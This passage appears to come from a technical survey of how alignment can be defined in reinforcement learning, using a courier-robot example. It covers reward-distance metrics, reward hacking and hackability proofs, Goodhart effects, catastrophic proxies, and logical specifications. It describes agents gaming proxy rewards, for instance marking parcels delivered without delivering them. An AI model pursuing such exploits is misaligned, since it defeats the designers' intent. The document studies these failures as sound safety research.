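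In 32-state environments with random dynamics, Skalse and colleagues found that a STARC metric correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC distances are harder to estimate in large environments. For a simulated robot arm, their sampling method estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is zero, and 1.71 between two opposite rewards. It still ranked the five rewards they tested in the expected order.

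### What accuracy on the data guarantees

Designers who can't compare a learned reward with the intended one can still test it on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. Skalse and colleagues note that a low error on such a test guarantees accuracy only on that distribution, and that optimising the reward changes the distribution.

Suppose the courier data come from robots that took the bridge 60% of the time, took the road 39% of the time, and scanned at the depot 1% of the time. The proxy that rewards scans is off by 10 on 1% of the data, so its average error is 0.1. A courier trained on this proxy scans at the depot every time and has a regret of 9.5. If the robots had scanned at the depot 0.1% of the time, the average error would have been 0.01, but the regret would still have been 9.5. No level of test error is low enough to guarantee low regret for every data distribution.

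A low enough average error does give a guarantee for one fixed distribution that covers every option. A proxy can rank the depot above the bridge only if its errors on the two add up to at least 9.5. Each option makes up at least 1% of the first set of data, so the average error would be at least 0.095, and an average error below that rules out the mistake. The required accuracy depends on how rare the rarest option that matters is in the data, and in a large environment the data will omit many options.

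Gleave and colleagues showed in a maze that a reward function can have a small measured distance from the true reward and still produce bad policies. Their Mirage reward equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. On data from an expert, who never goes near that spot, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005, the same as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. On data from random exploration it was 0.017, lower than the 0.036 for a learned reward that produced good policies. But policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. When the expert's actions were mixed with random ones, the data included states past the wall, and the measured distance rose to 0.397.

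Mirage was designed to defeat these measures, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. But training itself searches for high reward, so it tends to find accidental errors that give too much reward for something rare.

### Is any imperfect proxy safe?

A designer might accept an imprecise proxy if improving it could never make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. Two rewards $R$ and $R'$ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

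$$V^{\pi}_{R}>V^{\pi'}_{R}\qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{\pi}_{R'}<V^{\pi'}_{R'}.$$

A proxy reward and an intended reward are unhackable if no move from one policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy value and lowers the intended value. The uninteresting cases are equivalent rewards, which rank all the policies identically, and trivial rewards, which give every policy the same value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains all stochastic policies, there are no other unhackable pairs. For example, a proxy that gives the courier 10 for taking either the bridge or the road and 0 for scanning at the depot is hackable, even though it ignores only the difference between two acceptable options. A courier that takes the bridge 90% of the time and otherwise scans at the depot gets 9 under this proxy and 8.55 under the intended reward. Switching to the road every time raises the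 proxy value to 10 but lowers the intended value to 8.

A policy's value is the sum of its occupancy measure weighted by the reward, so each reward defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures along which value rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some step raises value under one reward and lowers it under the other. The occupancy measures of all stochastic policies fill a region with volume, so such a step is possible from any point inside it. Two rewards avoid this conflict only if they have the same direction, which makes them equivalent.

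*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing how the two values change when the policy's action probabilities change slightly. This proof doesn't require value to be linear, so it also applies to an agent with the right reward but a wrong model of the dynamics.

Considering only good policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. For any positive $\epsilon$, the policies within $\epsilon$ of the optimum still fill a region with volume, and so do the policies that choose one action with probability at least 0.99 in every state.

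The exception is a finite set of policies. Among the courier's three deterministic policies, the proxy that treats bridge and road alike is unhackable because the set contains no mixtures of them. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set always allows some nontrivial, non-equivalent, unhackable proxy, provided that at least two of its policies have different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this condition to require that the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. If the only policies were "always bridge" and "always road", for example, any proxy would either rank them correctly (equivalent), reverse them (hackable) or treat them as equal (trivial).

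Simplifying a reward function isn't always safe, even with a finite set of policies. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms together. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task can't safely stand in for people's broader values, since the pair will almost always be hackable.

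That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, as they partly acknowledge when they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem makes no assumption about how the error arose or how hard the agent optimises, but it is this general because it counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely training is to produce it. It also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and well on the intended reward, which is rarely a danger. Cassidy Laidlaw and coauthors replace the all-or-nothing test with one based on correlation.

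Unhackability does not guarantee low regret either. The all-zero reward is unhackable with respect to any other reward, but a courier that optimises it may never leave the depot. Skalse and colleagues note that neither unhackability nor epsilon-value alignment implies the other.

### Why the intended value rises and then falls

Training passes through policies in a particular order, and the intended value often improves before it gets worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern with the same geometry.

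The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and deterministic policies at its corners. Training roughly follows the steepest increase in proxy value. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the proxy reward, and moving that way also raises the intended value if the angle between the proxy and intended rewards is less than 90 degrees. Once a face blocks that direction, training moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy value, but this may lower the intended value.

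For a single decision, the occupancy measure is just the three choice probabilities, so the courier's polytope is a triangle. Suppose training starts with equal probabilities and uses the proxy with the old toll, whose angle with the intended reward is about 15 degrees. Steepest ascent then has two legs:

| Point on the path | Bridge | Road | Scan at depot | Value under the proxy | Value under the intended reward |
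|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5 | 5.83 |
| Edge of the triangle | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | 7.53 | 8.7 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

On the first leg, the courier mainly stops scanning parcels at the depot, which is better under both rewards. After that, only the balance between bridge and road is left to change, and any shift that is better under one reward is worse under the other.

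Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. Let $R'$ be the proxy, let $\theta$ be an upper bound on its angle with the intended reward, and let $\lVert MR'\rVert$ be the proxy's steepest slope inside the polytope. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{V^{\pi_{i+1}}_{R'}-V^{\pi_i}_{R'}}{\lVert\mu^{\pi_{i+1}}-\mu^{\pi_i}\rVert}\;<\;\sin(\theta)\,\lVert MR'\rVert.$$

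The left side is the proxy value gained per unit of distance moved. While it exceeds the threshold, every reward within angle $\theta$ of the proxy also rises. Below the threshold, at least one of them falls.

The courier gains 6.16 per unit on the first leg and 0.71 on the second. With $\theta$ set at 20 degrees, the threshold is 2.11, so training stops at the edge with an intended value of 8.7. With $\theta$ set at 5 degrees, which is too low for this pair, the threshold is 0.54, so training continues to the end and the intended value drops to 8. The rule offers no protection if the designers underestimate the angle, and they can estimate it only if they can somehow evaluate the intended reward.

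Karwowski and colleagues tested thousands of combinations of small environments and randomly generated rewards. The intended value peaked and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Given the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every drop, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. It gives up reward because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle would fall, even if the intended one would have kept rising. If the toll were real, for example, the courier would lose 0.47 by stopping at the edge, without avoiding any drop.

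The drops don't depend on an adversary, because the errors were drawn at random. But random errors may not resemble the mistakes people make when they write or learn rewards, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail this way.

### One wrong state

A much bleaker result concerns agents of unlimited power. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider a finite world in which people assign every state a value between 0 and 1, and so does the agent. The designers can guarantee only that the two disagree on at most a certain fraction of states. The agent then optimises: as its power grows, the probability that the world ends up in one of the agent's highest-valued states approaches 1. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if every optimiser of this kind drives the expected human value down to that of the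 worst state. (Marklund and colleagues instead judge catastrophe partly by what would happen with no agent.)

If people don't rate all states equally and rate none as perfect, a disagreement on one state is enough for a catastrophic proxy to exist. To construct one, copy the human values and change the worst state's value to 1. In Cross and colleagues' example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach:

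| State | What happens | Human value | Agent's value (catastrophic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ab | Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ba | Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| bb | Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state, so having perfect states gives some protection. If people valued "aa" at 1, the agent would have to misjudge two of the four states. This protection disappears in a continuous world where values vary smoothly from state to state and reach both 0 and 1. There, a proxy can have a narrow spike at the worst state and match the human values almost everywhere else, however small the permitted disagreement.

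The result depends on unlimited optimisation. If all states start out equally likely, one of Cross and colleagues' optimisers gives each state a probability proportional to $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the agent's value for the state and $k$ is the optimiser's power. In the railway example, the expected human value is 0.5 at $k=0$, 0.26 at $k=10$ and 0.006 at $k=50$. In a larger world, the optimiser needs more power to reach a state that the agent overvalues. Suppose there are a million states, and people and the agent both value all but one of them at 0.9. People value the remaining state at 0, but the agent values it at 1. This optimiser reaches the bad state only about 2% of the time at $k=100$, and needs a power of about 138 to reach it half the time. An agent that could identify and reach its highest-valued state directly would go to the bad state at once.

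The result also depends on an adversarially chosen error, which the construction places where it does the most harm. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike is not a natural mistake, and that they prove such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Their model also leaves out the environment's dynamics, so the agent can reach any state. They take the result as a reason to limit optimisation, for instance with quantilizers, which pick an action at random from the best few percent instead of the single best.

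Cross and colleagues also study a less contrived error, in which the agent values everything people value but weights it differently. A restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and its budget forces a tradeoff between them. They prove that for any efficient combination, one where neither can improve without hurting the other, some agent with such values will settle on it or very near it. One such combination is as many meals as possible with no satisfaction. The agent will at least not waste resources, so how bad the outcome can be depends on how people rate the worst efficient combination.

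### Means treated as ends

Some errors in a reward are both natural and harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a reward that pays the agent for states that people value only because they lead to something else. Their example has three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. The agent can stay or try to move on, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$.
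- In the instrumental state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on to the terminal state.
- In the terminal state, the reward is a large number $M$, and the agent then returns to the common state.

People want the highest average reward per step. The best policy keeps moving. When $M$ is 20 and $\varepsilon$ is 1/15, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or 1.12 per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

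Suppose the proxy gives a small positive reward for the instrumental state, because the agent must pass through it to reach the terminal state. If that reward exceeds 1.25, staying in the instrumental state forever earns more proxy reward per step than cycling does, because the agent can collect the terminal state's reward of 20 only about once every 17 steps. A modest error therefore makes the worst policy optimal under the proxy.

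Marklund and colleagues describe such proxies as blends,

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V_*,$$

where $r$ is the intended reward, $V_*(s)$ measures how good it is to be in state $s$ given the rewards that will follow, and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. (Shifting or rescaling $\hat r$ makes no difference.) With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of about 0.13 is enough to make the worst policy optimal. They prove that any fixed degree of conflation has this effect once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough.

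The blend rewards the agent for $V_*$ itself on each step, so the agent can collect that reward repeatedly by staying where it is. Potential shaping with $V_*$ as the potential is similar but harmless, because it rewards the change in $V_*$ on each step and so gives the agent nothing extra for standing still.

Common methods of learning rewards can produce this mistake without any adversary. In these methods, people choose between short pieces of behaviour, and the reward is fitted as if they compared only the rewards within each piece. But people also consider where each piece leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps from the same state, the standard method learns $V_*$ plus a constant given enough data, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example with $\varepsilon=1/15$, the optimal policy for the learned reward is then the worst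 possible one whenever $M$ exceeds about 1.08.

The result assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy for its proxy, which is easy in this example because that policy is just to go to one state and stay there. Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that the environment must also meet: high-reward states are hard to revisit often, and some state that leads to them is easy to stay in but unpleasant in itself. They expect many realistic environments to meet both conditions, but their theorems about misalignment cover only the three-state example.

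## Can the intended objective be stated as a logical specification instead of a reward?

A reward that treats a means as an end goes wrong because the agent can collect it again on every step. A logical specification is a requirement that a whole trajectory either satisfies or doesn't, such as "always avoid the river and eventually reach the customer". It avoids this error because it doesn't add up rewards over steps.

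### The courier's task as a formula

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 to specify how computer systems should behave. Its formulas start from propositions, which are simple statements that are true or false at each step, and join them with "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$). Four operators refer to time. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give their meanings:

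- $\mathsf X\,a$: $a$ is true at the next step.
- $\mathsf F\,a$: $a$ is eventually true.
- $\mathsf G\,a$: $a$ is always true.
- $a\;\mathsf U\;b$: $a$ stays true until $b$ becomes true, which must happen at some point.

Let $d$ mean that the customer has the parcel and $m$ that the system shows it as delivered. The courier should eventually deliver the parcel, and never mark it as delivered before it is:

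$$\varphi=\mathsf F\,d\;\wedge\;(\neg m\;\mathsf U\;d).$$

The second part of the formula implies the first, but including both makes the formula easier to read. A labelling function connects the formula to the world by specifying which propositions are true in each state.

### Alignment and robustness in one unit

In Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, a policy's value under a formula is the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula. Designers can turn this value into a test by choosing a threshold $p$. A policy $\pi$ is then aligned under dynamics $P$ if

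$$\Pr{}^{\pi}_{P}(\varphi)\ge p,$$

and robust if the same inequality holds for every $P$ in the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$.

When $q$ is 0.95, the courier satisfies its formula with probability 1 by road, 0.95 by bridge and 0 by scanning at the depot. With $p=0.9$, both the road and the bridge are aligned. If $q$ may be as low as 0.6, only the road is robust.

With a logical specification, alignment and robustness are both measured as probabilities. A threshold of 0.9 always allows one failure in ten, whereas a tolerance for regret can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward. However, the probability of success doesn't reflect how bad a failure is, so losing a parcel counts the same as losing the robot. The threshold is also absolute, so if no policy can reach it, no policy is aligned, however close the best one comes.

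### From a formula to a reward

Reinforcement-learning algorithms need a reward at each step, while a formula applies to the whole trajectory. The usual solution is to translate the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that reads the propositions at each step and tracks progress on the task. The courier's automaton has three states. It starts in "waiting", moves to "done" if the parcel is delivered, and moves to "failed" if the parcel is marked first. It never leaves "done" or "failed".

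Giving a reward of 1 for the move to "done" turns the automaton into a reward machine, which is a reward function with a finite memory. The memory matters because a parcel that has been delivered and marked looks the same whichever happened first. To let the agent use this memory, designers pair each environment state with the machine's current state and train the agent on the pairs. The reward then depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so ordinary algorithms work. An optimal policy for the pairs is also optimal for the reward machine, provided the agent keeps track of the machine's state.

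However, an agent that maximises a discounted reward may not maximise the probability of success. Suppose the bridge takes 10 minutes, the road takes 20, and the discount factor is 0.99 per minute. A reward of 1 for a correct delivery is worth 0.86 on average by bridge and 0.82 by road, so the agent takes the bridge, although the road satisfies the formula more often. A discount factor above about 0.995 would make the agent take the road. But if the road took 1,000 minutes, the discount factor would have to exceed about 0.99995.

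Alur and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution, even for the requirement "eventually reach $b$". For any discounted reward the designers choose, there are transition probabilities under which its optimal policy is wrong. Rewards averaged over the long run can express "eventually reach" and "always avoid" exactly, but no single reward machine with averaged rewards expresses "reach $b$ infinitely often" in every environment.

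Some methods guarantee the right policy if a setting such as the discount factor is close enough to 1, but how close depends on transition probabilities that the designers don't know. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls the existing methods impractical for this reason and because they need so much data. Shao's algorithm keeps the guarantee and needs less data.

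### What a reward can express

Designers cannot always skip the formula and write an equivalent reward by hand if the reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no such reward.

In one of their examples, the agent has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable only if it takes a different action in each state. Suppose the agent passes through two rooms in turn, whatever it does, and presses a red or a blue button in each. Every policy's value is the sum of a part earned in the first room and a part earned in the second, so

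$$V_{\text{red, blue}}+V_{\text{blue, red}}=V_{\text{red, red}}+V_{\text{blue, blue}}.$$

If both policies on the left were better than both on the right, the two sums could not be equal. So no Markov reward can express the task, but a reward machine that records the last button pressed can.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They also show that a task may be expressible in each of several environments separately, while no single reward expresses it in all of them. This matters for robustness because designers who are unsure of the dynamics may be unable to write one reward that is right for the whole uncertainty set.

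Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when a Markov reward is enough. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent it if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: any two gambles can be compared, even if only to call them equally good.
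- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

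The factor in the last axiom acts as the discount, and it may differ from step to step. With only the first four axioms, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history. The button task violates the last axiom because the choice in the first room reverses which button is better in the second.

The test "at least probability $p$" violates independence. With $p=0.9$, the road and the bridge both pass, so they rank equally. If the courier instead scans at the depot 8% of the time in each case, the road mixture succeeds with probability 0.92 and passes, while the bridge mixture succeeds with probability 0.874 and fails. No expected reward can reproduce this pattern. Designers can still train the agent to maximise the probability of success, since the resulting policy passes if any policy does. But a goal such as "the cheapest route that succeeds at least 90% of the time" needs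 methods that handle constraints separately.

### A failure probability of 0 or 0.001

Suppose the courier works indefinitely and must never fall into the river, a requirement written as $\mathsf G\,\neg\text{river}$. It can work along the riverside, where each trip carries a small, unknown risk of sliding in. Or it can take an old ferry once, with a 10% chance of going overboard, and then work inland with no further risk. For comparison, suppose a reward function gives 1 for each trip the courier starts dry, including the ferry crossing, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per trip.

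| | Riverside, risk 0 | Riverside, risk 0.001 per trip | Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of never falling in | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Probability of not falling in during 1,000 trips | 1 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| Discounted value | 100 | 91.0 | 90.1 |

Changing one transition probability by 0.001 takes the riverside policy from certain success to certain failure and makes the ferry the best choice under the formula. The riverside policy loses only 9% of its discounted value and remains the best choice by that measure.

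Alur and colleagues give a similar example in which the change to the dynamics can be arbitrarily small. The policy that is optimal for the changed dynamics satisfies the requirement with probability 0 under the original dynamics, where another policy would satisfy it with probability 1. Long-run average rewards have the same weakness, so it comes from the infinite horizon, not from the use of logic.

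This sensitivity makes the robust version of the definition very hard to satisfy. If the uncertainty set includes even a one-in-a-billion risk of an accident per trip, the riverside policy's worst-case probability of success is 0. Data can't rule out such a risk, because even at a risk of 0.001 per trip, the courier would complete 1,000 trips without an accident 37% of the time.

Yang and colleagues prove that a formula is learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a trajectory satisfies it. Learnable here means that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a limited number of samples in any environment. "Eventually" and "always" formulas generally fail this condition. Alur and colleagues independently prove that safety requirements as a class are not learnable.

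The proof by Yang and colleagues compares two environments in which the agent waits in one state and has two actions, each with a probability $p$ of moving it on. In one environment, the first action leads to the target and the second to a dead end. In the other, the actions are swapped. Until the agent has moved on at least once, the environments look identical, so the agent can only guess. To choose well with probability at least $1-\delta$ in both, it needs at least

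$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta=0.05$, that is about 2,300 samples if $p$ is 0.001 and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. The agent doesn't know $p$, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. When Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms, the samples they needed did increase steeply as $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

The theorem covers all environments, so designers can avoid its limitation by knowing more about theirs, such as the smallest transition probability that can occur. They can also set a deadline. If the requirement is only to stay dry for 1,000 trips, and the risk is one in a billion per trip, the riverside policy succeeds with probability of about 0.999999. A formula with a deadline also seems better for most real tasks, since few robots have to work indefinitely.

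### The satisfaction margin

In signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic for measurements such as distance and speed, "robustness" has yet another meaning, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula. For a condition such as $f(s)>c$, the margin at each step is $f(s)-c$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

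Suppose the courier must always stay more than 2 metres from the river and eventually come within 1 metre of the customer's door. On one trip, it stays at least 2.5 metres from the river and gets within 0.2 metres of the door. The two margins are 0.5 and 0.8 metres, and the overall margin is the smaller of the two, 0.5 metres. If every distance on that trip had changed by less than half a metre, the courier would still have satisfied the formula.

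Unlike the worst-case value, which describes a policy, the margin describes a recorded trajectory. A large margin doesn't show what the courier would do if its position sensor were wrong, because the error might send it somewhere else. The average margin can also rank policies differently from the probability of success. A policy with a margin of 5 in nine trips out of ten and −1 in the tenth averages 4.4 but fails 10% of the time, while a policy with a margin of 0.1 on every trip never fails.

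Margins are useful in training because they reward partial progress, whereas a true-or-false formula may give no reward until the agent succeeds by luck. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) use a related logic that gives each formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which serves as the agent's reward at every step. They measured task completion on 12 standard tasks without showing this measure to the agent. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, completion averaged 95% over training with graded rewards, 5% with true-or-false rewards and 99% with the task's original hand-written reward.

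They report that graded rewards always did at least as well as true-or-false ones. Their results mostly support this, but in the Frozen Lake grid graded rewards scored 59% and true-or-false ones 62%. Rewarding the agent at every step for the formula's degree of truth also means that it is again maximizing a sum over time, so the best policy for the graded reward need not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

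### Refining a specification

A formula can be correct and still give the agent too little guidance. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program that makes such a formula more detailed. It works with tasks that consist of reaching some regions while avoiding others, in sequence or as alternatives. When the agent does badly on one stage of a task, AutoSpec examines the trajectories from that stage and tries up to four kinds of change. Tests in small navigation tasks gave these results for the probability of satisfying the specification:

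| Problem | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target region includes a blocked room that traps the agent | Keep only the part that successful runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path goes through a dangerous passage | Add the places where runs failed to the region to avoid | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy to learn | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is out of reach from some starting points | Train only from promising starting points | 40% | 80% |

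In a larger task with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the probability of success from almost 0 to about 60% when Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with a learning algorithm that explores one stage at a time. AutoSpec failed with another algorithm, which spreads its exploration over all stages, because there were no successful runs to learn from. These are large improvements, but the policies are still far from reliable. None of the policies in these tests reached the threshold of 99%, which the researchers deliberately set high.

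Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trajectory satisfying AutoSpec's refined specification also satisfies the original. This prevents AutoSpec from making the task easier by changing what counts as success. It also means AutoSpec can't repair an original specification that permits something the designers don't want.

Programmers usually write the labelling function by hand, and *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) points out that such code is error-prone and hard to reuse. The paper instead writes the conditions into the formula. For a warehouse robot, "has the right box" becomes a statement that the robot is within a distance $r$ of the pickup point, the box's code is H123 and its weight is below 10. A general-purpose logic solver then checks the statement. Experiments on continuous control tasks suggest that this works for complex goals if the training method also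 learns from failed attempts, by treating whatever the agent reached as if it had been the goal.

### A formula can be wrong too

People who write the wrong reward may also write the wrong formula. The courier's formula, for example, omits delay, so a courier that maximises its probability of success takes the road even when $q$ is 0.95, with a regret of 1.5 under the intended reward. Switching from the bridge to the road raises the probability of success but lowers the intended value, so the formula is as hackable as an imperfect reward.

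Errors in the labels can do more damage. Suppose the programmers have no sensor at the customer's door and set $d$ to true whenever the system records a "delivered" scan. Then $d$ and $m$ become true together, and a courier that scans the parcel at the depot satisfies the formula with probability 1. Its regret is 9.5, the same as under the faulty proxy reward. Leaving out part of a formula can be just as harmful. If the designers had written only $\mathsf G(\neg m\vee d)$, "never marked unless delivered", a courier that did nothing would satisfy it.

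Adalat and Belardinelli compared formulas with hand-written rewards on three of the AI Safety Gridworlds, again using a measure of task completion hidden from the agent. In a grid where the agent must stay out of the water, the graded formulas scored 77% and the hand-written reward 97%. In one with a conveyor belt, the scores were 29% and 61%. The formulas did slightly better in the box-pushing grid, 53% to 50%, where the hand-written reward ignores the irreversible push. Writing the task in logic therefore didn't ensure better behaviour, though part of the gap may arise because the formulas used only what the agent could observe, while hand-written rewards sometimes use more.

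The objection is right that logic doesn't solve the problem of finding out what people want. But logic makes some mistakes easier to find, because a tester can check a short formula against example trajectories, and can check whether a policy satisfies it without knowing how the agent was trained. Logic is also better for stating limits that nobody wants to trade against speed or cost. A reward is more natural for tradeoffs such as the courier's delay, and designers can use both. A courier that maximises the intended reward, subject to a success probability of at least 0.9, takes the bridge when $q$ is known to be 0.95 and the road when $q$ may be as low as 0.6.

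## Can alignment be defined as robustness over a set of possible rewards?

Designers who can write down neither the intended reward nor a correct formula may still be able to list what the intended reward could be. The list then serves as an uncertainty set of rewards, $\mathcal R$. Under this proposal, a policy is aligned if its value is acceptable under every reward in the set:

$$\min_{R\in\mathcal R}V^{\pi}_{R,P}\ge c,$$

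where $c$ is the lowest value the designers will accept.

Suppose the courier's designers don't know whether a "delivered" scan matters in itself, so their set contains both the intended reward and the proxy. At $q=0.95$, the worst case is 9.5 for the bridge, 8 for the road and 0 for scanning at the depot. The maximin choice is therefore the bridge, which is the right policy, and the designers can find it without knowing which reward is the intended one.

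Now suppose they are unsure only about the cost of delay, and every reward in their set gives 10 for a scan anywhere. Scanning at the depot earns 10 under all of these rewards, so it is the maximin choice. Its regret under the intended reward is 9.5.

If the set contains the intended reward, any policy that passes the test is worth at least $c$ to the designers. A policy that fails may still be aligned, because it may have failed under a reward that nobody intended.

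Uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain dynamics, because a policy's visit frequencies don't depend on the reward. For a finite list of rewards, finding a maximin policy reduces to solving a linear program, even without rectangularity.

However, the rewards need a common zero. Subtracting 20 from every entry of the proxy doesn't change its ranking of policies, but it lowers the proxy values of the three options to −10.5, −12 and −10, all below their values under the intended reward. The worst case then depends only on the proxy, so scanning at the depot becomes the maximin choice.

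### A training penalty as a set of rewards

Many training methods subtract a penalty that depends on the policy's action probabilities, which is called policy regularisation. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that this amounts to robustness against a particular set of reward changes. Suppose an adversary may add a change $\delta(a)$ to the reward of each action in state $s$, chosen from a set $\mathcal D_s$ independently of its choices in other states. The most it can take from the policy on that step is

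$$\Omega_s(\pi)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal D_s}\Big(-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\delta(a)\Big).$$

The policy's worst-case value therefore equals its ordinary value with $\Omega_s$ subtracted at every step.

If $\mathcal D_s$ is a ball, meaning that the squares of the changes add up to at most $\alpha^2$, the penalty is $\alpha\sqrt{\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)^2}$. This is largest for a policy that always takes the same action, so the agent spreads its choices. In the courier example, a ball of radius 10 around the proxy is just large enough to include the intended reward. Its maximin policy takes the bridge 35% of the time, takes the road 27%, and scans at the depot 38%. This policy guarantees 3.5 and earns 5.5 under the intended reward, far below the 9.5 earned by the policy for the two-reward set. A set can contain the intended reward and still give a poor policy if it also contains many rewards that nobody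 would intend.

Developers of language models use a different penalty. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, describe the usual procedure. The model is trained to maximise a learned reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, which is the model before this stage of training. For a single prompt the objective is

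$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,R'(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

and the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{R'(a)/\beta}$.

Derman and colleagues derive this penalty from a set in which the reward for action $a$ can fall by as much as $\beta\ln(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$. If the new policy gives a response ten times as often as the reference policy, the response may be worth $2.3\beta$ less than the proxy reward for it. This set changes with the policy, so it is not a list of things the designers might have meant. But a fixed set gives the same penalty, namely all changes that satisfy

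$$\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{-\delta(a)/\beta}\le1.$$

The condition allows large errors only on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. It also requires the proxy to undervalue some responses if it overvalues others. The courier's proxy overvalues the depot scan by 10 and is right about the rest, so the intended reward is outside the set for every $\beta$. Adding a constant to the intended reward brings it inside, but the guarantee drops by the same constant. If the reference policy takes the bridge 60% of the time and the road 39%, and scans at the depot 1%, the results are:

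| $\beta$ | Bridge | Road | Scan at depot | Guaranteed intended value | Actual intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 39% | 1% | – | 8.82 |
| 2 | 75% | 23% | 2% | 7.23 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 3% | 4% | 1.58 | 9.06 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0.03 | 2.73 |

The penalty therefore provides robustness to a wrong reward, but how much depends on $\beta$ and on how often the reference policy makes the mistake. Designers can compute the guarantee only if they know the proxy's errors.

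Derman and colleagues show that a penalty on action probabilities protects against uncertain dynamics only if it also grows with the size of the value function. Planning with such a penalty is much faster than solving the robust problem directly. In a five-by-five grid, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the direct method.

### Correlated proxies

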